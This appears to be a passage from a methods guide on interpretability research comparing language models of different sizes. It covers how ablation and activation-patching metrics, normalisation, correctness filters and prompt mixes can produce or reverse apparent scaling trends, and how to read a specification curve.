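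Single ablations also fail to reveal the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads in GPT-2 small by single ablation barely distinguished eight documented backup heads from the rest (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the three name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. Heads labelled as backups vary in their behaviour, though. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers were intact.

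Researchers comparing several model sizes can reduce the problem by reporting each component's direct contribution alongside its ablation effect. If only the ablation effect changes with size, the trend may come from the rest of the network.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

Single-component effects don't add up to the effect of a group. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they corrupted the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but by only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but push toward the wrong name when it is corrupted.

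*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* explains why single-site patching can miss such interactions. Suppose head A feeds head B, and one number describes each output, $a$ and $b$. Patching A lets B recompute, so in the simplest case the states follow a line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$. The experiment never leaves these two lines, and the term

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

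is zero on both. Adding any multiple of it to an explanation changes no single-site result, but it does change the prediction for altering both heads together.

Single-site patching misses more as the number of sites grows. In the space of explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less, single-site patching on such straight-line connections can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. The same formula gives 89% with ten. If a mechanism involves more heads in a larger model, patching them one at a time therefore leaves more possible explanations open.

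Real networks aren't exactly linear, so single-site patching can partly detect interactions between sites. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it could in principle distinguish all the cubic explanations tested. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites were changed together.

A direct test needs four measurements. Let $Y(u,v)$ now be the logit difference with A's output set to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let 0 stand for each head's clean output. The contrast

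$$T = Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

is zero if B's effect is the same before and after the change to A. For S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small, the typical size of $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect in the median run, though the largest single contrast in a run had a median of 17.4%. Because the test fixes the name mover's output, it doesn't measure how the S-inhibition head changes what the name mover writes. The test adds only two measurements per tested state, so a researcher could repeat it on the main pair of heads at every size.

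## Choosing the metric and its scale

A patching or ablation experiment produces a set of logits for each prompt. Researchers can turn these into a single number per model in several ways, and the same runs can give different trends with model size depending on which they choose.

### One ablation, three trends

Suppose a small model and a large model each choose between only two answers, and removing one attention head lowers the logit difference by 1 in both. The logit difference starts at 1 in the small model and 4 in the large one. The probability of the correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the logit difference.

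| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, before → after | 1 → 0 | 4 → 3 |
| Probability, before → after | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| Effect in logits | 1 | 1 |
| Effect in probability | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Effect as a share of the baseline | 100% | 25% |

The effect in logits measures how much the head adds to the model's preference for the correct answer, which is the same amount in both models. The effect in probability measures how much removing the head changes the model's output probabilities. These barely change in the large model because its other components are enough to make the correct answer almost certain. The share measures how much of the model's preference comes from the head, which is all of it in the small model and a quarter in the large one.

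The trends can even be opposite. If removing the head lowered the large model's logit difference by 2, the effect in logits would double from the small model to the large one, but the effect in probability would still fall from 0.23 to 0.10. For small effects, the change in probability is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the change in logit difference. That factor is 0.25 at $d=0$ and 0.018 at $d=4$.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They consider logits the more natural unit because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of the residual stream.

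That argument is good within one model, but different models may have logits on different scales, which is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also reports probabilities. If a large model's logits were all twice as big as a small model's, every head would seem twice as important. Dividing by the baseline cancels this difference.

Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's name task, the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03. Patching one such head in GPT-2 small lowered it by 0.022, short of their detection threshold of 0.027. When they used three unrelated names, the corrupted probability was 0.0005, and they missed both known negative heads using probability but found them using logit difference. If the corrupted probability is closer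 to zero in larger models, their negative heads will seem weaker.

### Normalised recovery

Zhang and Nanda divide a patch's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The denominator of $R$ often changes with model size. Suppose the logit difference goes from −1 to 1 in a small model and from −4 to 4 in a large one. A patch that adds 1 logit in both gives $R=0.50$ in the small model and $R=0.125$ in the large one. Even if the patch added 3 logits in the large model, $R$ would be 0.375, so a threefold increase in the raw effect would look like a decline.

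The denominator doesn't always grow with model size. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reports accuracy on the name task of 99% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 69% for Llama-3.1 8B. On addition, Qwen scored 30% and Llama scored 95%. These models come from different families, and accuracy is only a rough guide to the logit gap, but researchers should still check the denominator separately for each task.

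Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so anything that brings the two answers' logits closer together looks like recovery. In the example above, damage that brought the logit difference to zero would raise it by 1 logit in the small model and 4 in the large one, with $R=0.50$ in both. Looking at each answer's logit separately helps show whether the patch raised the correct answer's logit or only lowered the wrong one's.

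### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a model's whole output distribution with and without an intervention:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Here $P$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the distribution after the intervention. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. It counts every deviation, so it can detect components that work against the correct answer, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. In the two-answer example, it falls from 0.11 in the small model to 0.01 in the large one.

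KL divergence depends on how confident the full model was. Suppose a circuit running on its own gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.6. If the full model gave it 0.7, the divergence is 0.02. If the full model gave it 0.99, the divergence is 0.46. The circuit chooses the correct answer in both cases, so its accuracy is the same.

The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from five Pythia models show how much the choice of metric and scale can matter. One metric, retained accuracy, is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

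| Model | KL divergence | Retained accuracy | Edges in circuit | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.25 | 84% | 409 | 30.9% |
| 160M | 0.29 | 96% | 1,407 | 12.3% |
| 410M | 0.32 | 98% | 3,581 | 4.4% |
| 1B | 0.52 | 94% | 915 | 9.1% |
| 1.4B | 0.56 | 90% | 2,277 | 2.8% |

The KL divergence between circuit and full model rises at every step up in model size, so its rank correlation with size is +1. Retained accuracy rises up to 410M and then falls, and its rank correlation with size is only 0.1. Some of the rise in KL may come from the full models' predictions becoming more confident with size. But both measures worsen between 410M and 1.4B, so the circuits for the two largest models probably do match their full models less well.

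### Accuracy and other thresholded scores

Accuracy records only whether the correct answer scores highest. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts in both models, and an average of 1 in the small model and 4 in the large one. Removing a head that adds 1 logit to this difference lowers accuracy from 84% to 50% in the small model, but by only about 0.1 percentage points in the large one.

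A patch can also have a large effect without crossing the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the fractional fall in logit difference reflects a patch's success better than the share of predictions that flip. The average logit difference in its name task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A patch that lowered the difference to 0.1 on every prompt would remove 97% of the average difference but flip no predictions.

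Thresholds also matter for claims about depth. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several metrics by layer. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. A researcher looking for the layer where the answer appears could report either layer.

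### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about thresholds in ordinary test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if models perform at chance below a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

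Exact-match accuracy can make steady per-token improvement look like a sudden jump. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed changing, the curves became much smoother.

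Later work has found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted scores on two multiple-choice exams against pre-training loss, the model's average prediction error on training text. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same was true of two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both are nonlinear functions of the logits, though, so this result doesn't rule out a smoother change in the logits themselves.

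The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to discontinuities that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as emergent. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below their cut-off despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with many random seeds and measured each model's largest loss on any token of the answer. Although this score is continuous, the runs fell into separate clusters. With only one run per size, a jump between sizes could therefore occur because the runs happened to land in different clusters.

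Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation correctly accounts for some jumps, but not all. For an internal measurement, a jump in a thresholded score is weak evidence that the mechanism changed suddenly until the researcher plots the underlying continuous score.

### A reversal between two metrics

Thresholding can reverse a trend as well as sharpen it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a case from biology, though the trend there is with dataset size, not model size.

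Kendiukhov studied scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Its attention weights give a score to every ordered pair of genes, and researchers have used these scores to guess which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov compared the scores with a database of known regulatory pairs in nine sets of runs, with each set using 200, 1,000 and 3,000 cells.

One metric was F1, computed on the 100 highest-scoring targets for each gene. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of selected pairs that are in the database) and recall (the fraction of database pairs that are selected). It fell in all nine sets between 200 and 1,000 cells, and in seven of the nine between 1,000 and 3,000. The other metric was AUROC over the full ranking. Its average rose from 0.858 at 200 cells to 0.925 at 1,000 and 0.934 at 3,000, and it didn't fall in any set.

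The two metrics give different results because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while F1 depends only on which pairs fall within each gene's top 100. The data had 1,930 genes, so the top-100 rule selected about 193,000 of the 3.7 million possible pairs. Only 51 of the possible pairs were in the database, so F1 would be about 0.0005 even if the rule selected all of them. If a true pair moves from the middle of the ranking to just below the cut-off, AUROC rises and F1 stays the same. A drop from 90th to 110th among its gene's targets lowers F1 but barely affects AUROC.

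The rise in AUROC may not be due to more data either, because larger samples also contained more cell types. In separate experiments, AUROC had almost no correlation with sample size when the mix of cell types was fixed (rank correlation −0.05) and a weak negative correlation within one cell type (−0.33, p = 0.08). However, these experiments scored gene pairs by correlations in gene activity instead of scGPT's attention, and their AUROC was only 0.52–0.56. They suggest, but can't establish, that cell composition contributed to the original rise.

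### Counting components

Some studies ask how many components account for, say, 80% of an effect. If every head contributed equally, that would take 39 of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M and 1,152 of the 1,440 in Pythia 12B, although the effect is just as evenly spread in both. Reporting the percentage of heads instead would remove this difference, but a mechanism that uses five heads in both models would then fall from 10% of the heads to 0.3%.

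Both problems appear in Makou and colleagues' circuits. From 70M to 1.4B parameters, the number of edges in the circuit rises more than fivefold, but their share of all possible edges falls to less than a tenth of its starting value, mainly because the number of possible edges grows from about 1,300 to 81,000. The rank correlation with model size is +0.5 for the count and −0.9 for the share.

The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads per layer, so they have the same number of possible edges. From the 410M model to the 1.4B model, the circuit's edge count and its share of possible edges both fall by about a third. But the 1.4B circuit also retains less of its model's accuracy, so it may be smaller partly because it leaves out more of the mechanism. Circuit sizes are easier to compare when every circuit reproduces its full model equally well.

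The level of agreement required can itself change the order. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small. One had ordinary further training, and the other had adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to mislead it. These are the edges each needed to recover a given share of the logit difference on the name task:

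| Share recovered | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The models have the same number of possible edges, so the change in order comes entirely from the cut-off. Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to call a circuit. By that standard, "components needed for 80% of the effect" doesn't measure circuit size.

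Mueller and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by testing circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges, and taking the area under the curve. But these sizes are still percentages, so a mechanism with a fixed number of edges would score better in a larger model.

### Matching the metric to the claim

The wording of the claim should determine the main metric.

| Claim about larger models | Main metric | Report beside it |
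|---|---|---|
| The head adds more support for the correct answer | Change in logit difference | Baseline logit difference and the effect in probability |
| Removing the head changes the output more | Change in probability or accuracy | Baseline probability and the effect in logits |
| The model relies more on the head | Share of the baseline | The raw effect and the baseline |
| More components take part | Count at a fixed level of recovery | Total number of components and results at other levels |
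| A smaller fraction of the network takes part | Share at a fixed level of recovery | The count itself |

The claim behind the 54-specification grid was that a patch "moves the answer more" in larger models. That wording could refer to either logits or probability, and in the two-answer example the trend was flat in logits but falling in probability. A paper making this claim therefore needs to state which scale it means and report results for the two metrics in separate groups.

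Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. That is a sensible default for finding components within one model. In comparisons across model sizes, a disagreement often means that the baselines differ, so it is worth finding the cause before deciding which metric to trust.

Any ratio should come with its raw effect and baseline. A reader who sees that the logit difference fell "from 4 to 3" can work out the effect in logits, in probability and as a share, but "25%" gives only the share. Converting an average effect over many prompts to probability requires the baseline for each prompt, not just the average. If half the prompts have a logit difference of 0 and half have 8, the average is 4, but removing 1 logit from each lowers the average probability by 0.12, compared with 0.03 if every prompt started at 4. Saving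 both answers' logits for every prompt lets other researchers calculate the effect on other scales without running the models again.

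## Choosing which prompt pairs to keep

Most patching results are averages over prompt pairs, so they depend on which pairs the researcher keeps. The usual filter keeps only the pairs a model answers correctly. This filter alone can produce a trend with model size, but omitting it also causes problems.

### Why researchers filter by correctness

Mueller and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only if the model performs the task well on both the original and the altered prompts. A model that fails may have no mechanism for the task, or may use a different one from models that succeed.

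In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models something false, for example that London is the capital of Poland, then asked for the capital. Smaller models gave the remembered answer less often, but this need not mean that they rely more on the prompt. On questions about who wrote a book, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8B got nothing right even without the false statement, so they had no remembered answer for the prompt to override. On capitals, models of 1.4B and above recalled at least 85% of the answers, so the results for those models do reflect a conflict between memory and prompt.

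Filtering also prevents false successes. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) counts a patch as successful if the model ends up preferring the target answer. A model that already preferred that answer would pass regardless of the patch, so the study keeps only pairs where the unpatched model answers correctly. This retained 90–98% of pairs on two easy tasks but 57–77% on a harder one. A stricter filter requires correct answers to both prompts in a pair. If correctness on one prompt is independent of correctness on the other, this filter keeps 36% of pairs for a model with 60% accuracy and 81% for a model with 90% accuracy.

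A correct answer is only a rough guide to whether a model has a mechanism. A model guessing between two answers is right half the time. Conversely, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. As models grow, a larger share of their errors comes from failed recall rather than missing facts. Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly therefore tends to remove facts the model never stored if it is small, and facts it stored but couldn't recall if it is large.

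### How the filter creates a trend

Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on 50 easy pairs and by 0.2 on 50 hard ones, in both a small and a large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs answered correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Hard pairs answered correctly | 10 | 40 |
| Average effect on all pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average effect on correct pairs | 0.70 | 0.53 |

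The filtered average is $(50\times0.8+10\times0.2)/60 = 0.70$ in the small model and $(50\times0.8+40\times0.2)/90 \approx 0.53$ in the large one. The head seems to matter less in the large model, although its effect on each pair is the same in both. If the effect were 0.2 on easy pairs and 0.8 on hard ones, the filtered average would instead rise from 0.30 to 0.47.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the error. Let $A$ be the effect on a pair, and let $C$ be 1 if the model answers the pair correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The filtered average is $E[AC]/E[C]$, and subtracting the average over all pairs gives

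$$\text{gap} = \frac{E[AC]}{E[C]}-E[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

In the example, the gap is $0.12/0.60=0.20$ for the small model and $0.03/0.90=0.03$ for the large one. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions about why some pairs are harder. With $p$ for accuracy, $r$ for the correlation between effect and correctness, and $\sigma_A$ for the standard deviation of the effect, it becomes

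$$\text{gap} = r\,\sigma_A\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The square root is 2 at 20% accuracy, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. If $r$ and $\sigma_A$ stay the same across model sizes, the filter's distortion shrinks as accuracy improves.

Pan and Pan measured such a gap in models' answers to arithmetic problems, without looking at internal activations. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model gave the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the 1,000 original problems. It passed the changed version of 50.7% of all problems and 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Three other models, with accuracies between 48% and 79%, had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and two of these gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek-v4-pro ranked first of the four models on all problems but third on solved problems, where less than a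 point separated the top three.

With factual questions, the filter also keeps different kinds of fact for different models. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), larger models extend their recall to rarer topics rather than improving evenly on all topics. The facts kept for a large model therefore include more obscure ones, so any difference in how models handle obscure facts will look like an effect of size.

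The filter matters much less when accuracy is high. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compared training the same intervention on only correctly answered prompts with training it on all prompts. Its two models answered 82% and 87% of the prompts correctly, and dropping the filter lowered their final scores by 1.8 and 0.9 points.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report a case where filtering may have hidden a trend. They measured how far patching a single direction just before the output could move the answer, relative to replacing the whole input. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes, this relative effect rose by a median of 30% per task in Qwen2.5 and 41% in Llama. On RAVEL, a question set filtered separately for each model, it rose by only 5% and 4%. They didn't test whether the filter caused these smaller rises, and one of their name-task prompt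 sets showed similarly small rises of 3% and 8%.

### Facts each model knows and facts all models know

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) directly compares two filters. It tests three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5 on three tasks: the name task, repeated sequences of random tokens, and 493 facts with one-token answers. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time in greedy order, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals caused 80% of the possible damage. A low count means that the task depends on a few heads.

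Venkatesh ran the factual task twice. One run used the facts that each model knew, and the other used only the facts that all three models in a family knew. These are the counts, from the smallest model to the largest:

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts each model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
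| Facts all three know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

When each Pythia model is tested on the facts it recalls correctly, factual recall seems to concentrate into very few heads as the models grow. When the test is limited to the 84 facts that all three models recall correctly, the number of heads involved nearly doubles between 1.4B and 6.9B. Both comparisons use the same models and ablation method.

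Both results can be correct because the 84 shared facts are a small part of what the largest model can recall. The three Pythia models recalled 91, 265 and 357 facts. Removing four heads from the 6.9B model could destroy recall of all 273 unshared facts but only 13 of the shared ones, which would still be 80% damage overall.

The shared facts are also easier. In the 6.9B model, the correct answer's average lead was 1.10 logits on the shared facts and 0.65 on all the facts it knew. Overturning a larger lead takes more damage, so a count based on accuracy could rise even if the model used the same heads for both sets. But the heads seem to differ too. The model's most important head was in layer 4 for all known facts and layer 16 for the shared ones.

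Expressing the counts as a share of all heads removes the reversal, but the two sets of facts still give very different results. The shares are 94%, 9% and 0.4% on the facts each model knows, and 94%, 13% and 9% on the shared facts.

For Qwen2.5, Venkatesh's table gives a count of 1 for every model, but the text says the 0.5B model needs eight ablations, so the trend is either flat or a fall from 8 to 1. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, and a separate test supports a difference between them. Removing every head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B.

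Venkatesh also concludes that Qwen2.5's mechanism is stable across facts of different difficulty. This test was weaker than the one for Pythia because the Qwen2.5 models shared 230 facts, 70% of what the largest model knew, compared with 24% in Pythia. A count of 1 also leaves no room for a decrease.

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to attention design. Each Pythia head has its own keys and values, the vectors that help determine what a head attends to and what it copies. In Qwen2.5, each group of six or seven heads shares one set. Disabling a shared set affects the whole group, so it isn't equivalent to disabling one head's set in Pythia.

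Attention design is also confounded with training data, tokeniser and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The wording of the factual prompts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen2.5. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the question's wording shifted how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by 95 percentage points. Attention design may well explain part of the contrast, but isolating its effect would require models that differ only in attention design.

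### Comparing four filtering rules

The last column applies each rule to the easy-and-hard example, assuming that the large model answers every pair the small one does.

| Rule | Question | Main cost | Small, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | How much does the head matter across the whole set? | Includes pairs for which a model may have no mechanism | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Each model's correct pairs | How much does the head matter when each model succeeds? | Each size has different pairs | 0.70, 0.53 |
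| Pairs all models answer correctly | Do the models differ on pairs that even the weakest can do? | Leaves few pairs, mostly easy | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Matched difficulty | Do the models differ on equally hard pairs? | Needs a good measure of difficulty | 0.50, 0.50 |

Using no filter keeps the prompts identical across model sizes and uses all the data. But if the head's average effect rises with model size, the effect might have grown on every pair, or the larger model might do the task correctly on more pairs. Plotting the effect separately for correct and incorrect pairs helps to distinguish these two explanations.

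**Keeping each model's correct pairs** is the right choice for describing how a model succeeds on the tasks it can do, but it can't show by itself that a mechanism has changed. A simple check is to split the larger model's average into one for the pairs both models answer correctly and one for the pairs only the larger model does. In the example, these averages are 0.70 over 60 pairs and 0.20 over 30, so the second group accounts for the whole decline.

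**Pairs all models answer correctly.** The weakest model limits this set, so adding an even weaker one can change every other model's results. A shared set also misses changes that occur only on harder pairs. Suppose the head's effect in the large model were 0.6 on the 30 pairs that only that model answers correctly. The unfiltered average would rise from 0.50 to 0.62, but the shared set would still give 0.70 for both models.

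*Failure by Interference* (2025) relaxed its correctness filter for combinations of model and task where no altered prompts remained. This kept those models in the comparison but selected their prompts by a different rule. Dropping them would have kept the rule constant but narrowed the range of model sizes.

**Matched difficulty.** The researcher groups pairs by difficulty, using a measure such as how common a fact is in training text, then averages the effect within each level and gives the levels the same weights in every model. The researcher can also apply a correctness filter, as in the table. There, the small model has only ten correct hard pairs, which carry half the total weight, so each counts five times as much as an easy pair and the estimate becomes noisier.

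Matching is also only as good as the measure of difficulty. Pan and Pan reweighted GLM-5.3's solved problems by their number of steps, which removed only 23–34% of the gap. Step count was a poor measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 passed the changed version of 55% of the problems with 11 steps but only 32–43% of those with three to eight.

Researchers can also match on confidence, for example by choosing pairs for each model where its logit difference is close to 2. This gives the models equal baselines but, like correcting for task performance, can remove part of the trend under study. At a given confidence, a large model's pairs will also tend to be harder than a small model's.

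Pan and Pan recommend using every item when the outcome can be measured on all of them, and stating which items a score covers. A patching effect can be measured whether or not the model answers correctly, so researchers should always report the unfiltered result beside the filtered one. They should also report how many pairs remain at each size, since circuit-discovery studies can discard many.

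### Filters on token length and minimum effect

Patching one position at a time is simplest when both prompts have the same number of tokens, so researchers often discard pairs whose lengths differ. Unlike a filter based on correctness, this one doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so it keeps the same pairs at every size when the models share a tokeniser.

Model families with different tokenisers can split the same word into different numbers of tokens. Mueller and colleagues avoided this in their name task by using only names that are a single token in every model they tested. This filter narrows the set of prompt pairs. Common words are more likely to have their own token, so it may exclude the rare names and facts on which large and small models differ most.

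A minimum-effect filter is riskier for a comparison across sizes. In their study of invented drug names, Mo and colleagues matched token lengths and also required the real drug name to raise the probability of the correct definition by more than 0.1 over a fully invented name. They started with ten sets of variants for each of 653 drugs, and the two filters left 168 sets. Removing cases with no signal is reasonable when the aim is to locate an effect, and the models they patched were all about the same size.

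Applying the same threshold across model sizes would shrink a real trend. Suppose the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both models, and average 0.1 in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. Keeping only effects above 0.1 discards the weakest half of the small model's pairs but only the weakest 16% of the large model's. The averages become 0.26 and 0.36, so a threefold difference looks like an increase of about 40%.

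Researchers often set a minimum gap to avoid dividing by tiny values, but the pooled ratio from the 54-specification grid usually avoids this problem without discarding pairs. If some selection is unavoidable, researchers could use one model to select the pairs for all sizes, though the results would then apply only to pairs on which that model shows the effect.

### When the trend depends on the kind of prompt

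Even with identical prompts at every size, the mix of prompt types can determine the direction of a trend. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied how much a word's logit rises because it has just appeared in the prompt. They put four kinds of text before factual questions such as one about Germany's capital:

- a false answer to the question ("counterfactual")
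- a true statement on a similar subject ("related")
- a true statement on another subject ("irrelevant")
- a single random word ("random")

They then fitted a power law, $E=aN^b$, where $E$ is the rise in the logit of the misleading word and $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive $b$ means the effect grows with model size.

| Text before the question | $b$ in Cerebras-GPT, 111M–13B | $b$ in Pythia, 410M–12B |
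|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random | +0.22 | +0.16 |

In Cerebras-GPT, the boost from a false answer fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The exponents have the same signs in both families, and none of their 95% confidence intervals includes zero. This is good evidence that whether the boost grows or shrinks with model size depends on the kind of text, at least when measured in logits. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copying and the filtering out of inappropriate information both strengthen with size, but they studied only the models' outputs and didn't intervene inside the models to test this explanation.

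An average over prompt types can therefore rise or fall with model size, depending on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of false-answer and random-word prompts, the average boost in Cerebras-GPT falls from 5.3 logits in the smallest model to 2.1 in the largest. If 87% of the prompts used random words, the two models would have about the same average.

A correctness filter could reverse the trend by changing this mix. After a false answer, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model preferred the misleading word to the correct one by an average of 5.5 logits. After a random word, it preferred the correct answer by about the same amount. In the extreme case, the filter would leave only random-word prompts for the smallest model and keep both types for the largest. The average boost would then rise from 0.8 logits in the smallest model to 2.1 in the largest, although it falls with size when all prompts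 are included.

Irrelevant text can also reverse how small and large models rank. Fouilhé and colleagues placed prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens of this prose raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In the 160M and 410M models, adding more prose lowered that share. Longer lists of other countries' capitals made nearly all the Pythia models follow the false statement less often. In other model families, the effect of unrelated prose was inconsistent, and Fouilhé and colleagues warn against generalising from a single template and dataset. The same caution applies to the wording of the contrasting prompts used to build a probe.

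## Running all the analyses and reading the specification curve

Only the layers and token positions in the grid need separate model runs, so the researcher can store the output of those runs and compute all 54 specifications from it.

### From model runs to a curve

1. Run each model on every clean prompt and save each layer's attention output at the two positions. For Pythia 12B, with 36 layers and a width of 5,120, this takes about 0.7 gigabytes per 1,000 pairs at two bytes per number.
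2. Patch one layer and one position at a time into the corrupted run, which makes 72 patched runs per pair in Pythia 12B. From each run, store the logits of both answers and $\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, the term that converts a logit into a probability. Store the same three numbers for the unpatched runs.
3. Apply each specification's layer rule, position, metric and pair filter to the stored numbers, to get one average effect per model.
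4. Compute the rank correlation between those effects and parameter count. With six models and no ties it can't be exactly zero, so every specification has either a positive or a negative trend.
5. Sort the 54 correlations and plot them as dots from lowest to highest. Beneath the dots, draw one row for each of the grid's 11 options, and put a tick under every dot whose specification uses that option.

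Mahale saved computing time in the same way. The study's 1,320 circuit searches produced 15,840 specifications because Mahale applied every combination of four metrics and three size thresholds to the output of each search.

Some specifications will give no result, for example because a filter leaves the smallest model with no pairs. The plot should show them as gaps, since failures are rarely spread evenly. In Mahale's study, the rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 52% of specifications. It discarded 0.3% of the specifications for one metric and 78% for another. As a result, the first metric, one of four, supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

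### What "63% positive" hides

Suppose that 34 of the 54 trends are positive. The counts below are invented.

| Choice | Option | Positive trends |
|---|---|---|
| Layer rule | Largest effect | 12 of 18 |
| | Relative depth 0.5 | 11 of 18 |
| | Average from 0.25 to 0.75 | 11 of 18 |
| Position | Differing token | 17 of 27 |
| | Final token | 17 of 27 |
| Metric | Logit difference | 12 of 18 |
| | Share of the gap | 11 of 18 |
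| | Probability | 11 of 18 |
| Pair filter | All pairs | 9 of 18 |
| | Each model's correct pairs | 18 of 18 |
| | Pairs all models answer correctly | 7 of 18 |

The positive trends are spread almost evenly over the options for every choice except the filter. On the plot, the ticks for "each model's correct pairs" would all lie under positive dots, meaning that every analysis using that filter finds the effect growing with model size. A paper could report that 63% of defensible analyses show this growth, which sounds like moderate support, but that percentage alone would not show how the result depends on the filter.

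Because the grid is fully crossed, each of those 18 specifications has counterparts that differ only in the filter. Switching to the shared pairs turns 11 of the 18 trends negative, and removing the filter turns nine negative, so the filter is responsible for these changes. One possible explanation is that the head matters more on the hard pairs that only the larger models answer correctly.

The 63% also depends on which options the researcher listed, even when the models and prompts stay the same. Without the shared-pairs option, 27 of 36 trends (75%) would be positive. Without the per-model filter, 16 of 36 (44%) would be positive.

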